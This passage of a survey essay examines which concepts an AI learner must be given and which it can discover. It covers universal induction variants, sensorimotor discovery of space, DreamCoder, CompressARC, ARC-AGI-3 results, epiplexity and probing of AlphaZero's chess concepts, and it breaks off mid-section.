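Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds this distinction into a version of Solomonoff induction. Unlike AIXI's programs, each of Ortega's generates a whole interaction history, so it gives probabilities to actions as well as observations. But the agent updates the weight of a program p only by how well p predicted the observation:

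$$w_t(p)=\frac{w_{t-1}(p)\;\nu_p(o_t\mid h,a_t)}{\sum_q w_{t-1}(q)\;\nu_q(o_t\mid h,a_t)}$$

Here h is the history before step t, and ν_p(o_t | h, a_t) is the probability that p gives to the observation o_t after the action a_t. The formula does not include the probability that p gave to the action, so taking an action changes no weights until the agent receives the next observation.

Ortega explains the rule with two programs, p and q, that predict the same responses from the world but different actions. Suppose they start with equal weights, and p chooses "left" 90% of the time and q 10%. The agent acts on a randomly drawn program, as in Thompson sampling, so its first action is "left" with probability 1/2. If it counted a first "left" as evidence, the weight of p would rise to 0.9, and a second "left" would raise it to about 0.99, so the agent would become nearly certain of p from its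 own actions alone.

Under Ortega's rule, the world's responses cannot separate p from q either, so the agent needs another way to learn what to do. Ortega has the agent continue patterns it finds in its observations, rather than making reward fundamental. For example, a coin toss might decide whether the world or the agent answers each question in a stream. The world's answers are observations and count as evidence. When the agent must answer, it aims to give the answer the world would have given.

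Let D_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world's probabilities and the agent's for the t-th answer the agent has to give. If the odds that the coin assigns an answer to the agent never exceed r, then

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t]\;\le\; r\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true program for the world. The regret bound already limits the agent's total excess loss on everything the world supplies. Because the coin chooses which answers the world supplies, those answers are representative of the ones the agent must give, and the limit carries over with the factor r.

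If every question has exactly one right answer, the same limit applies to the expected number of wrong ones. For a world with a prior weight of 2^-1,000 and a fair coin, the agent should give at most 693 wrong answers, however long it runs. If it has to answer nine questions out of ten, the limit is about 6,240. Ortega shows that the world may also use different rules for different kinds of question. Since new questions keep arriving, the agent can't succeed by memorising answers and must in effect learn to tell the kinds apart without labels.

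The guarantee requires that the coin toss be independent, given the history, of the answer the world would give, and that the agent not know the result before it commits to its own answer. If a signal revealed in advance when the agent would have to answer, a program could fit every answer the world supplied and still give quite different answers whenever the signal appeared. The theorem covers only agreement with the world's pattern, and Ortega does not claim that the agent will collect much reward or be safe.

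An agent gets no evidence from actions it never tries, as with the door in Leike and Hutter's example. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that actions that are rare in training can also lead to large errors. If a course of action appears in one of every thousand training runs, and the agent later takes it every time, the agent's total prediction error can be a thousand times as large as in training. Planning makes this more likely, because a planner tends to choose actions whose results its model expects to be better than they are.

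### Is the split between actions and observations a built-in concept?

Ortega's programs only generate symbols and do not distinguish actions from observations. The interface determines whether the agent or the world produces the next symbol, and the update rule treats the agent's symbols differently from the world's. The designer therefore builds the distinction into both the interface and the update rule, rather than supplying it as a hypothesis about the environment.

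Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent without the special update rule. This agent, "joint AIXI", predicts actions and percepts with a single universal distribution, so its own actions change the weights of its hypotheses. They test it in an environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes confident that the next percept will be a copy.

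These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that the predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Whether the same is true of environments that involve chance remains open. An agent may therefore be able to learn a good deal without treating its actions specially, but planning in joint AIXI still requires knowing which symbols the agent can choose.

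Excluding an agent's own actions from its evidence is also a substantive assumption. If two copies of the same deterministic program move at the same moment, each copy's move reveals the other's. Ortega compares the update rule to causal decision theory, which treats a choice as an intervention. Wyeth and Hutter associate joint AIXI with evidential decision theory, in which a choice can be evidence about the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a Solomonoff prior over joint histories, and states that such priors always couple the agent's policy with its environment.

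### Sensors and motors with unknown meanings

An agent may know which signals it sends and which it receives without knowing what they mean. Pierce and Kuipers's robot, which discovered that its distance sensors form a ring, started this way. The researchers grouped its sensors by the average difference between two sensors' readings and by how often each sensor's readings fell in various ranges. Someone could calculate both measures from a recording of the robot's random movements.

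The later steps need control. The agent generates candidate features from its sensor readings and tries to control each one with its motors. It keeps those it can control as "local state variables". It then learns "homing" behaviours, which bring such a variable to a target value, and "path-following" behaviours, which move the robot while holding the variable there, such as moving along a wall at a fixed distance. Finally, the agent replaces its continuous world with a finite set of views and actions. Pierce and Kuipers stress that places do not exist for the agent at the start, so it has to discover or invent them.

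The simulation made this easier. The robot moved through a 6-by-4-metre room where nothing else moved, and it stopped at once when its motor signals were zero. The agent could therefore attribute every change to its own commands, and it started with the knowledge that zero signals changed nothing. The sensors had no noise, and the motors' effects on them were smooth and roughly linear almost everywhere. Pierce and Kuipers note that real sonar may violate the smoothness assumption. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, later described the work as solving "a very restricted version of this problem".

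Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, demonstrated a procedure by which a simulated organism, with arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles, could work out how many dimensions the space around it has. They suggested that brains may arrive at notions such as body, space and object by trying to explain, with a small number of parameters, how sensory inputs depend on motor outputs. This is close to the emergence view, with the compression applied to the effects of action.

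The original procedure needed unrealistically precise measurements. Philipona, O’Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, describe a more robust one, which they tested on a simulated rat's head surrounded by nine lights. Each eye had 40 light-sensitive cells, and the head also had two ears and eight whiskers. A random mixture turned these 90 signals into 300 inputs. On the motor side, random combinations of 300 outputs controlled sixteen quantities: six for the position and orientation of the head, and five for each eye. The algorithm had access only to the 300 inputs and 300 outputs. It then worked in three steps:

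1. With the lights still, it varied its outputs and found 14 independent ways in which the inputs could change. The number is not sixteen because each eye's pupil and eyelids both affect only the total light that enters.
2. With its outputs fixed, it observed the inputs while the lights moved, and found 27 independent changes, three for each light.
3. It put the two sets together and found only 35 independent changes instead of 41, so the sets had six dimensions in common.

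These six dimensions represent changes that either the head or the lights can produce. If the head moves slightly to the left, the inputs change as they would if all the lights moved to the right. No movement of the lights has the same effect as closing an eyelid. A rigid body in a space of d dimensions can move in d(d + 1)/2 independent ways, which gives three in a plane, six in ordinary space and ten in four dimensions. The algorithm's six dimensions therefore correspond to a three-dimensional space. Any reversible recoding of the inputs would give the same result, because movements that had the same effect on the inputs would still do so.

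The algorithm needed more than a recording of the inputs. It also needed a record of when its own outputs were constant, and it relied on the experimenters to keep the lights still during the first step. The theory assumes smooth effects and sensors rich enough to register every change in the surroundings, and the simulated rat reacted without delay. Most importantly, the designers chose to look for space in the changes that the body and the environment can both produce. The agent discovered the number of dimensions using that method. The algorithm could not yet separate rotations from shifts in position.

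Later simulations take a similar approach. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration*, an agent controlled a robotic arm with a retina at its end. It learned a set of states with the shape of a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to the direction it faces. Terekhov and O'Regan, in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, also show how a naive agent can acquire spatial notions, but they consider it little studied how agents acquire concepts that do not depend on a particular sensory code.

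### Recovering hidden variables by intervening

Acting can also identify hidden variables that passive data leave undetermined, as in the round Gaussian cloud. Suppose two sensors report a mixture of hidden variables x and y:

$$s = x\,\mathbf{a}+y\,\mathbf{b}$$

Here s is the pair of readings, and **a** and **b** are unknown directions in the plane of those readings. Suppose also that x may influence y through y = cx + noise, where x and the noise are Gaussian. Then observation alone cannot determine **a**, **b** or c.

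Now suppose the agent has one action that holds x fixed and another that holds y fixed. While x is fixed, only y varies, so the readings lie on a line in the direction **b**, and fixing y likewise gives a line in the direction **a**. From these two directions, the agent can calculate x and y for any pair of readings, apart from their scales. It can then test whether x influences y by holding x at different values and seeing whether y shifts, and test whether y influences x in the same way.

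The agent needs both actions. If it can fix only x, then for any number k, its data fit the following description equally well:

$$s = x\,(\mathbf{a}+k\,\mathbf{b})+(y-kx)\,\mathbf{b}$$

In this description, y − kx replaces y. Fixing x still leaves the readings on a line in the direction **b**, so no experiment with x can show whether y or y − kx is the natural variable.

Causal representation learning studies such problems. Its theorems extend this kind of argument to many variables, typically if each intervention changes the mechanism of only one hidden variable and every hidden variable is changed by at least one intervention. Nonlinear sensors such as cameras generally require further conditions. Motors, however, rarely act on one variable at a time. Pierce and Kuipers's agent, for example, first had to derive separate controls for rotating and advancing.

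The condition on interventions also affects what counts as emergent. A designer who gives an agent a button that sets exactly one hidden variable has already chosen which variable the agent will find, as the Pacman program's ghost bits singled out ghosts. The agent still has to learn how that variable appears in its sensors.

### Must a competent agent have a model of its environment?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at a wide enough range of tasks must have an internal model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without one, because the world is its own best model. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that every state can be reached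 from every other.

The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when the agent pushes it. The agent can press button A, which succeeds if the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or button B, which succeeds if it opens more than k times. If k is 6, the agent should choose B, which succeeds 65% of the time. If k is 7, it should choose A, which succeeds 62% of the time. The switch from B to A indicates that the door's probability of opening is about 0.7. If the agent performs at least 90% as well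 as the best possible agent, the theorem guarantees that the error in this estimate is below about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps.

Richens and colleagues prove that goals of more than one step are essential, since an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals, and it fell in roughly the way the theorem predicts for more reliable agents.

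*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state of the environment. However, it still defines goals in terms of the environment's true states. If goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent needs to know nothing about the hidden states.

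The theorems apply to problems whose states are already defined. The proofs show that the agent's choices contain information about how those states follow one another, but not that an agent with a camera would divide its world into those states, or that it has a separate internal variable for any of them. This limits what the theorems can contribute to the debate about concepts. They also do not show that the agent must learn by acting. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents learned from records of random behaviour.

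A predictive model of this kind may also leave the direction of causation undetermined. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. The transition probabilities almost always fit Y affecting X just as well, and an agent can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which direction is right. But earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent needs a causal model if it must cope with a sufficiently large range of changes to its environment. Similarly, the agent with the two lamps could predict them without knowing which was the cause, as long as nobody disconnected one.

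## What must be supplied when data and computation are limited?

An agent can learn in about twenty trials which of two lamps controls the other, because it has only a few explanations to compare. Solomonoff's predictor compares all programs at once, and its guarantees don't account for the time this would take. An agent on a real computer has to search for hypotheses, so computing time may limit it long before data does.

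### Search cost and reusable abstractions

Levin search is the simplest general method. It runs all programs, giving shorter ones more time, until one of them reproduces the data. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, describes such a search as general but too costly for most practical purposes. The corresponding measure of difficulty, Levin complexity, adds a charge for running time to a program's length:

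$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t : U(p)=x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\}$$

There are 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so finding one that runs for t steps takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, or 2^Kt. At a billion steps per second, a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand steps takes about 18 minutes to find. A 60-bit program with the same running time takes about 37,000 years.

A missing 30-bit definition therefore adds only about 30 bits to the regret bound, but it may make the search a billion times as long. Storing the definition under a short name speeds up later searches, but each new name also gives the search another option at every step. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly

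$$\text{breadth}^{\,\text{depth}}$$

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions worth considering at each point. Suppose a task needs 32 calls to a set of 15 basic functions. There are about 4 × 10^37 such combinations. If the learner adds 20 well-chosen functions, so that five calls are enough, there are 35^5 combinations, or about 53 million. With 55 added functions instead of 20, a five-call program would take 32 times as long to find. A learner should therefore name only what it expects to use often.

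### Finding one feature at a time

Levin search looks for the whole program at once. Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, propose looking for one property of the data at a time. At each step, the learner searches for a pair of short functions. The descriptive map turns the data x into a shorter string r, called the residual, and the feature f turns r back into x. The pair is acceptable if it saves at least a little:

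$$\ell(f)+\ell(r)<\ell(x)$$

The learner then treats the residual as its new data and repeats the procedure.

A string might consist of ten runs of 1s, each followed by a 0. If the first run has 100 ones, the next 101, and so on up to 109, the string has 1,055 bits. The first descriptive map counts the ones in each run, which leaves ten numbers of 7 bits each, or 70 bits. Because these numbers rise by one, the second map keeps only the first number and how many there are, which takes about 11 bits. The learner can calculate all these numbers from the string, so it doesn't have to guess them.

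Suppose every feature and every descriptive map takes 10 bits. The complete program contains two features and the last residual, so it takes about 31 bits, and searching for it all at once means trying about two billion candidates. The incremental learner searches for one feature and its descriptive map at a time. Together these take 20 bits, so each step means trying about a million candidates. With ten features, searching all at once means trying more than 2^100 candidates, while the incremental learner tries about ten million in total.

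Franz and his co-authors prove that if the learner always chooses the shortest feature, the features and the final residual share almost no information, and their total length is close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The method thus produces separate parts, which a preference for short programs alone does not guarantee.

But the theory has its own version of the opaque program. A universal machine counts as a feature of any string that can be shortened by more than the machine's own length. The residual is then the shortest program for the string, so the learner gains nothing. Franz and colleagues expect this feature to be long enough on a natural machine that many strings will have shorter features.

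Each step an incremental learner takes must also shorten the code by itself. In Hutter's example, only the last two observations together shortened the code, so an incremental learner would have to find both in a single, larger step.

Data can also be too limited. Franz points out that the first few digits of π may not contain enough information to work out the rule behind them. Mathematicians found the rule by using their knowledge of trigonometric functions.

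### DreamCoder: concepts from solved tasks

Incremental compression takes a single string apart. DreamCoder, which Ellis and his co-authors introduced in 2020 and published in its conference version in 2021, looks for what the solutions to many tasks have in common. It repeats three phases:

1. **Waking.** The system searches for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network suggests which functions are likely to be useful.
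2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites these programs in equivalent forms and looks for shared parts. It adds a part to its library if this shortens the library and the programs taken together.
3. **Dreaming.** It generates new tasks by running random programs from the library, solves them, and trains the network on the solutions.

The rewriting is necessary because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. In one example, the system solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. The two solutions were clumsy and looked different, but after rewriting, both contained the same fragment, which applies a function to each element of a list and which programmers call "map". Sequitur, which needs exact repetition, would not have found this fragment in the original solutions. The two solutions had about 10^14 possible rewritings, but a compact data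 structure let the system examine them within minutes.

| Domain | Tasks | What the designers supplied | What the system achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218 | general list functions, including map | about 20 new functions, including one for the nth largest number |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | the same kind of general functions | 79.6% of test tasks, up from 3.7% before learning |
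| Drawing | 160 images | a pen, loops, arithmetic on angles and distances | functions for polygons, circles and spirals |
| Block towers | 107 | a simulated hand and loops | functions for arches, staircases and bridges |
| Physics | 60 laws and identities | map, similar list functions, arithmetic | 93% of the laws, by way of vector algebra |
| Basic programming | 20 | a few functions from the 1959 language Lisp, and recursion | all 20 tasks, and its own version of map |

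Sorting shows how the library grew. The system first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five calls to the library, and the system found it in less than ten minutes. The same program makes 32 calls when written using only the starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than 10^72 years.

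In the drawing and tower domains, the full system solved nearly all the test tasks. Other methods, and versions of the system without the library or the network, never solved more than 60%, so the shared functions were essential to its success.

The researchers did not give the system the concept of an arch, but they chose its tasks, including some easy enough to solve at the start. If every list task had been as hard as sorting, the system would have found no solutions to compress in its first waking phase. In the physics experiment, the data were numerical examples of each law, so someone had already decided which quantities to measure. The researchers also used a convolutional network for images.

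The system needed more computation when it was given less to start with. Most domains took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, but learning twenty introductory programming exercises starting from the Lisp functions took about five days on 64 processors.

Later systems have reduced the computation this approach needs. Stitch, which Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, finds shared functions thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's procedure. Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a language model in a system called LILO. The language model helps write the programs and gives the new functions readable names. Because the language model already contains human concepts, LILO is weaker evidence than DreamCoder that concepts can emerge from compressing experience.

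### CompressARC: one puzzle and a carefully designed network

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to move every object one square to the right.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, which solves such puzzles by compressing them. It treats the puzzle and its unknown answer as one object and looks for a short description that reproduces all the known grids. That description also fills in the missing grid, on the assumption that the shortest description captures the rule. CompressARC uses a neural network with 76,000 parameters, which starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle being solved. Training minimises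 the information in the network's input plus the information needed to correct its output.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card. A standard image network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that CompressARC uses no pretraining, dataset or branching search.

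The network's design supplied a lot of knowledge instead. The network processes a puzzle the same way if its examples are reordered, its colours are swapped, or its grids are rotated or flipped. Black is an exception because it usually forms the background. ARC has nine other colours, which can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and a square grid has eight rotations and reflections, so the network handles up to 2.9 million versions of a puzzle as one. It has to use bits to treat one colour or direction differently from another.

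In one puzzle, the solver must colour a set of boxes according to their position: red above the centre, blue below, green to the right and yellow to the left. After training, nearly all the information in the network's input concerned the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table that matched colours with directions. The network found this table itself from a handful of examples. But Liao and Gu had given it separate storage for different combinations of example, colour, direction, row and column, so it already had a place for such a table.

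They also designed layers that shift a grid by one pixel or spread information across it in one of eight directions. The designers believe particular layers give the network particular abilities, such as connecting dots with lines. The network failed at tasks that no layer suited, including counting, rotating shapes, detecting whether regions are connected and simulating an agent. Compression selected and combined the operations the designers had provided, but within 20 minutes it did not make up for missing ones.

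CompressARC is also only a partial test of minimum description length, because Liao and Gu leave its 76,000 adjustable numbers out of the bit count, a choice they call "somewhat reckless".

### An AIXI approximation with 1,489 questions

Veness and his co-authors suggested that their Pacman program could replace the most recent bits of its history with the answers to yes-or-no questions. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). They state the questions, called predicates, in a higher-order logic that can refer to any computable property of the history. In principle, this removes the suffix tree's restrictions.

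Their main test was controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. At each step, the agent saw a positive test, a negative test or no test for each person. It could then quarantine some people, vaccinate some people or do nothing. The researchers generated 1,489 predicates for the agent, covering, for example, the observed infection rate in different groups and how often it had recently taken each action.

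There are about 10^448 ways to choose a subset of 1,489 predicates, so the agent could not compare them all. It used a faster method that looked for predicates useful for distinguishing between rewards, and mostly kept those about the infection rate and how fast it was changing. With weak vaccines, the agent learned to quarantine people almost all the time, and with stronger ones it mostly vaccinated. When the researchers kept the same 1,489 predicates but replaced the selection method with a standard one, the agent's performance did not improve with experience, so having the right concepts in the language was not enough.

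The agent also kept vaccinating people who had already been vaccinated twice, although further doses had no effect. No selection method could have corrected this mistake, because the supplied predicates, alone or together, didn't contain enough information to isolate the fact that further doses were useless. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect better domain knowledge to solve the problem. Their convergence guarantee likewise applies only if the supplied predicates can model the environment.

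The agent also got a concept from its interface. Its actions selected people by how central they were in the network, so it never had to discover that well-connected people matter more in an epidemic.

Ng wrote in a blog post with the same title that the approach extends AIXI approximations to essentially all efficiently computable functions, but introduces a "highly non-trivial feature-selection problem". With a more expressive language, the agent could represent more features but was now limited by which ones it could find.

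### ARC-AGI-3 and core knowledge

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games in which the player must explore an unfamiliar world, which neither CompressARC nor DreamCoder has to do. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal, sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has at most seven kinds of action.

The games assume only what the Foundation, following developmental psychologists, calls core knowledge:

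- **Objects** are coherent and persistent, and can move, collide or hide one another.
- **Geometry** includes symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside.
- **Physics** includes gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- **Agents** act with intentions and pursue goals.

The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also used description length to check that the games were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, they considered the games too similar.

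People can solve all the games, but at the launch in March 2026 the best AI system scored about 0.5% on a measure that compares its number of actions with a human player's. By July, the best verified score for a frontier model had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and up to 99.9% with software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a Foundation report). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a similar set-up by December.

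These systems form new abstractions while they play. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. At the same reasoning effort, preserving its earlier reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. This fits the argument about how much search is needed, since a player that loses its working concepts has to find them again.

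Smaller systems use similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs on a single graphics card and scored 75.56. The system tests hypotheses with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Zeng and colleagues' system has a model turn the raw grid into objects, variables and relations, then write the game's rules as a program.

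All of these players use language models trained on huge amounts of human text and code, which are full of objects, goals and rules. That training may have included earlier ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3, given a grid of numbers, correctly named the colours that ARC assigns to them, although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colours. The results show that a learner with a large stock of concepts can quickly build the ones a new game requires, but not how much of that stock was necessary.

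### What infants and newborn chicks bring with them

Psychologists have tested infants for core knowledge by measuring how long the infants look at an event. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge. They then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box, which suggests they expected the box to still be there.

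But a five-month-old has already seen a great deal, so the experiment can't show whether evolution built this expectation in. Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. In experiments that Justin Wood published in 2013, chicks spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. They could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. He and Samantha Wood later found that chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly instead of smoothly did not develop this ability normally, so it depends on experience.

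In 2023, Pandey, Wood and Wood gave neural networks similar experience. They simulated the chamber, recorded what a chick would see as it moved around, and trained vision transformers on the recordings. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about space than convolutional networks. The training encouraged them to form similar representations of images that were close together in time. Like the chicks, the networks could then recognise the object from new angles.

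A visual learner can therefore recognise that object from a new side without a built-in concept of it or a large and varied set of images. It does need something that leads it to treat successive views as alike, which the researchers supplied through the training rule. The experiment doesn't show that chicks learn in the same way, and recognising an object is a simpler task than expecting a hidden one to persist.

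The size of the genome also limits what evolution can supply. Franz calculates that the human genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 715 megabytes. This would be enough for many concepts, but most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence. He concludes that the algorithm behind human intelligence must be fairly simple.

### Epiplexity: structure for a learner with limited time

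Limited computation makes concepts harder to find, but it can also make them more valuable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure a learner can extract from data in a limited time. They start from a two-part code and allow only programs that run within a time limit T:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{\ell(P)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

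Here X is the data, and 𝒫_T is the set of probabilistic models that meet the time limit. The length of the best model, ℓ(P*), is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the learner can use. The second term, the average number of bits needed to encode the data with that model, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

Sensor readings scrambled with a secret key, as in the earlier cipher example, have a short description that no practical learner can find. A cryptographic generator similarly expands a short key into a long string. Finzi and his co-authors prove that if the generator is secure, its output has nearly maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any fast learner.

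The Game of Life shows the opposite effect, in which limited computation makes additional concepts useful. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time can calculate everything from the rules and the starting pattern. The rules also produce recognisable objects, such as the glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Directly simulating 400 steps on a grid of a million cells takes 400 million cell updates. A learner with the concept of a glider can predict that it will move 100 cells diagonally in that time, as long as nothing is in the way.

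The concept of a glider is useful only to a learner that can't run the full simulation. It saves no bits for an unlimited observer, who can already predict everything from the rules. This helps to answer the worry that the shortest program for a history might contain no recognisable objects, because a learner with limited time may do better with a longer program that does.

The mathematical evidence for this is still modest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and his co-authors prove that some data have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their size, which allows for only a little structure. For real data, they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per word to 3 over a million words and then stays there, the estimate is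 a million bits. The estimate indicates how much the network has learned, but researchers would have to probe the network to find out whether it contains anything like a separate variable for a glider. Finzi and his co-authors also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

### Necessary in principle and necessary in practice

A concept is necessary in principle if even a learner with unlimited data and computation would need it built in. For prediction, no computable concept is necessary in this sense, because a universal language can express all of them and the regret bound limits the extra prediction loss from leaving any one out. Even this learner needs an interface, a language, a prior and, if it acts, a way of exploring.

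Whether a concept must be supplied in practice depends on the learner's resources and on whether it can reach the concept in stages. A learner that can test 10^15 programs can find a missing definition of up to about 50 bits by brute force. A 200-bit definition is far too long to find this way. But if it consists of four 50-bit parts, each of which improves the learner's predictions or solves some task by itself, the learner can find them one after another with about four times the computation needed for the first. DreamCoder learned to sort lists this way, by first learning to filter them and to find their largest element.

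A learner can't find a secret key step by step. Knowing half of a 128-bit key doesn't improve its predictions, so it can't tell that it is getting closer. If the data depend on the key, the learner has to be given it.

Most concepts probably lie between these cases, and a designer can help an agent find them faster without supplying them. The designer can arrange tasks from easy to hard, as for DreamCoder, or build in symmetries, as for CompressARC. Both greatly reduce the search needed, but both rely on the designer knowing something about the world the agent will face. The same help would slow the agent down if hard tasks did not share parts with easy ones or if colours could not be swapped.

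## Do trained networks form concepts they were not given?

DreamCoder's concepts are easy to inspect because each is a short program in a library. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, often millions of them. For every input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. If a chess network has a concept of king safety, the concept exists only as a pattern in these activations, and researchers need special tests to find it.

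### Probing and intervention

A probe is a simple formula that predicts the value of a concept from the activations z of one layer. It is usually a weighted sum:

$$\hat c = w\cdot z + b$$

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to many labelled examples, leave the network unchanged, and test the probe on new inputs. They often report the result as R², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for.

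A good probe score means little by itself, because the concept may already be easy to read from the input. Suppose the input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the concept is "exactly one bit is 1". No weighted sum of the two bits equals this concept, but if a layer also computes the product x₁x₂, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ does. A probe that fails on the input and succeeds on a later layer therefore shows that the network has made the concept easier to read. Researchers also probe the network before training, since even random connections mix the inputs and can make a concept easier to read.

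Probing can't show that the network uses the concept, which might be a by-product of some other calculation. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations as if the concept had a different value and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Both tests usually begin with a concept that a person has thought of, so they can miss concepts that people don't have.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

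Most networks in which researchers had found human-like concepts had learned from human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, starting from random connection strengths. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed all twenty blocks of its network at many points during a million training steps. They looked for 116 concepts they had programmed and for components of the chess program Stockfish's position score. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, which AlphaZero had never seen.

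For many chess concepts, probes did poorly on the raw input. They also did poorly on AlphaZero's network from before training until about 32,000 training steps, when scores began to rise sharply over the first ten blocks. The researchers also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting piece values were close to those chess teachers use, such as nine pawns for a queen.

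By 2,000 training steps, piece values and control of space influenced the evaluation, while king safety, mobility and threats became important much later. Former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that later versions differed mainly in how they handled attacks on the king.

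McGrath and colleagues did not test whether AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and the match with human concepts was incomplete. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network at first, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline across the layers of a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters. The early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. These networks may compute human concepts at one stage but base the final choice of move on something else.

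Separate training runs also produced networks that favored different moves. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of 86% or more, and two others gave the other reply 89% or more. An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), nevertheless describes the development of concepts as remarkably consistent between two runs.

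### Concepts that grandmasters did not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them first. When AlphaZero considers a move, it examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻, and looked for a direction v that separated them at every step t:

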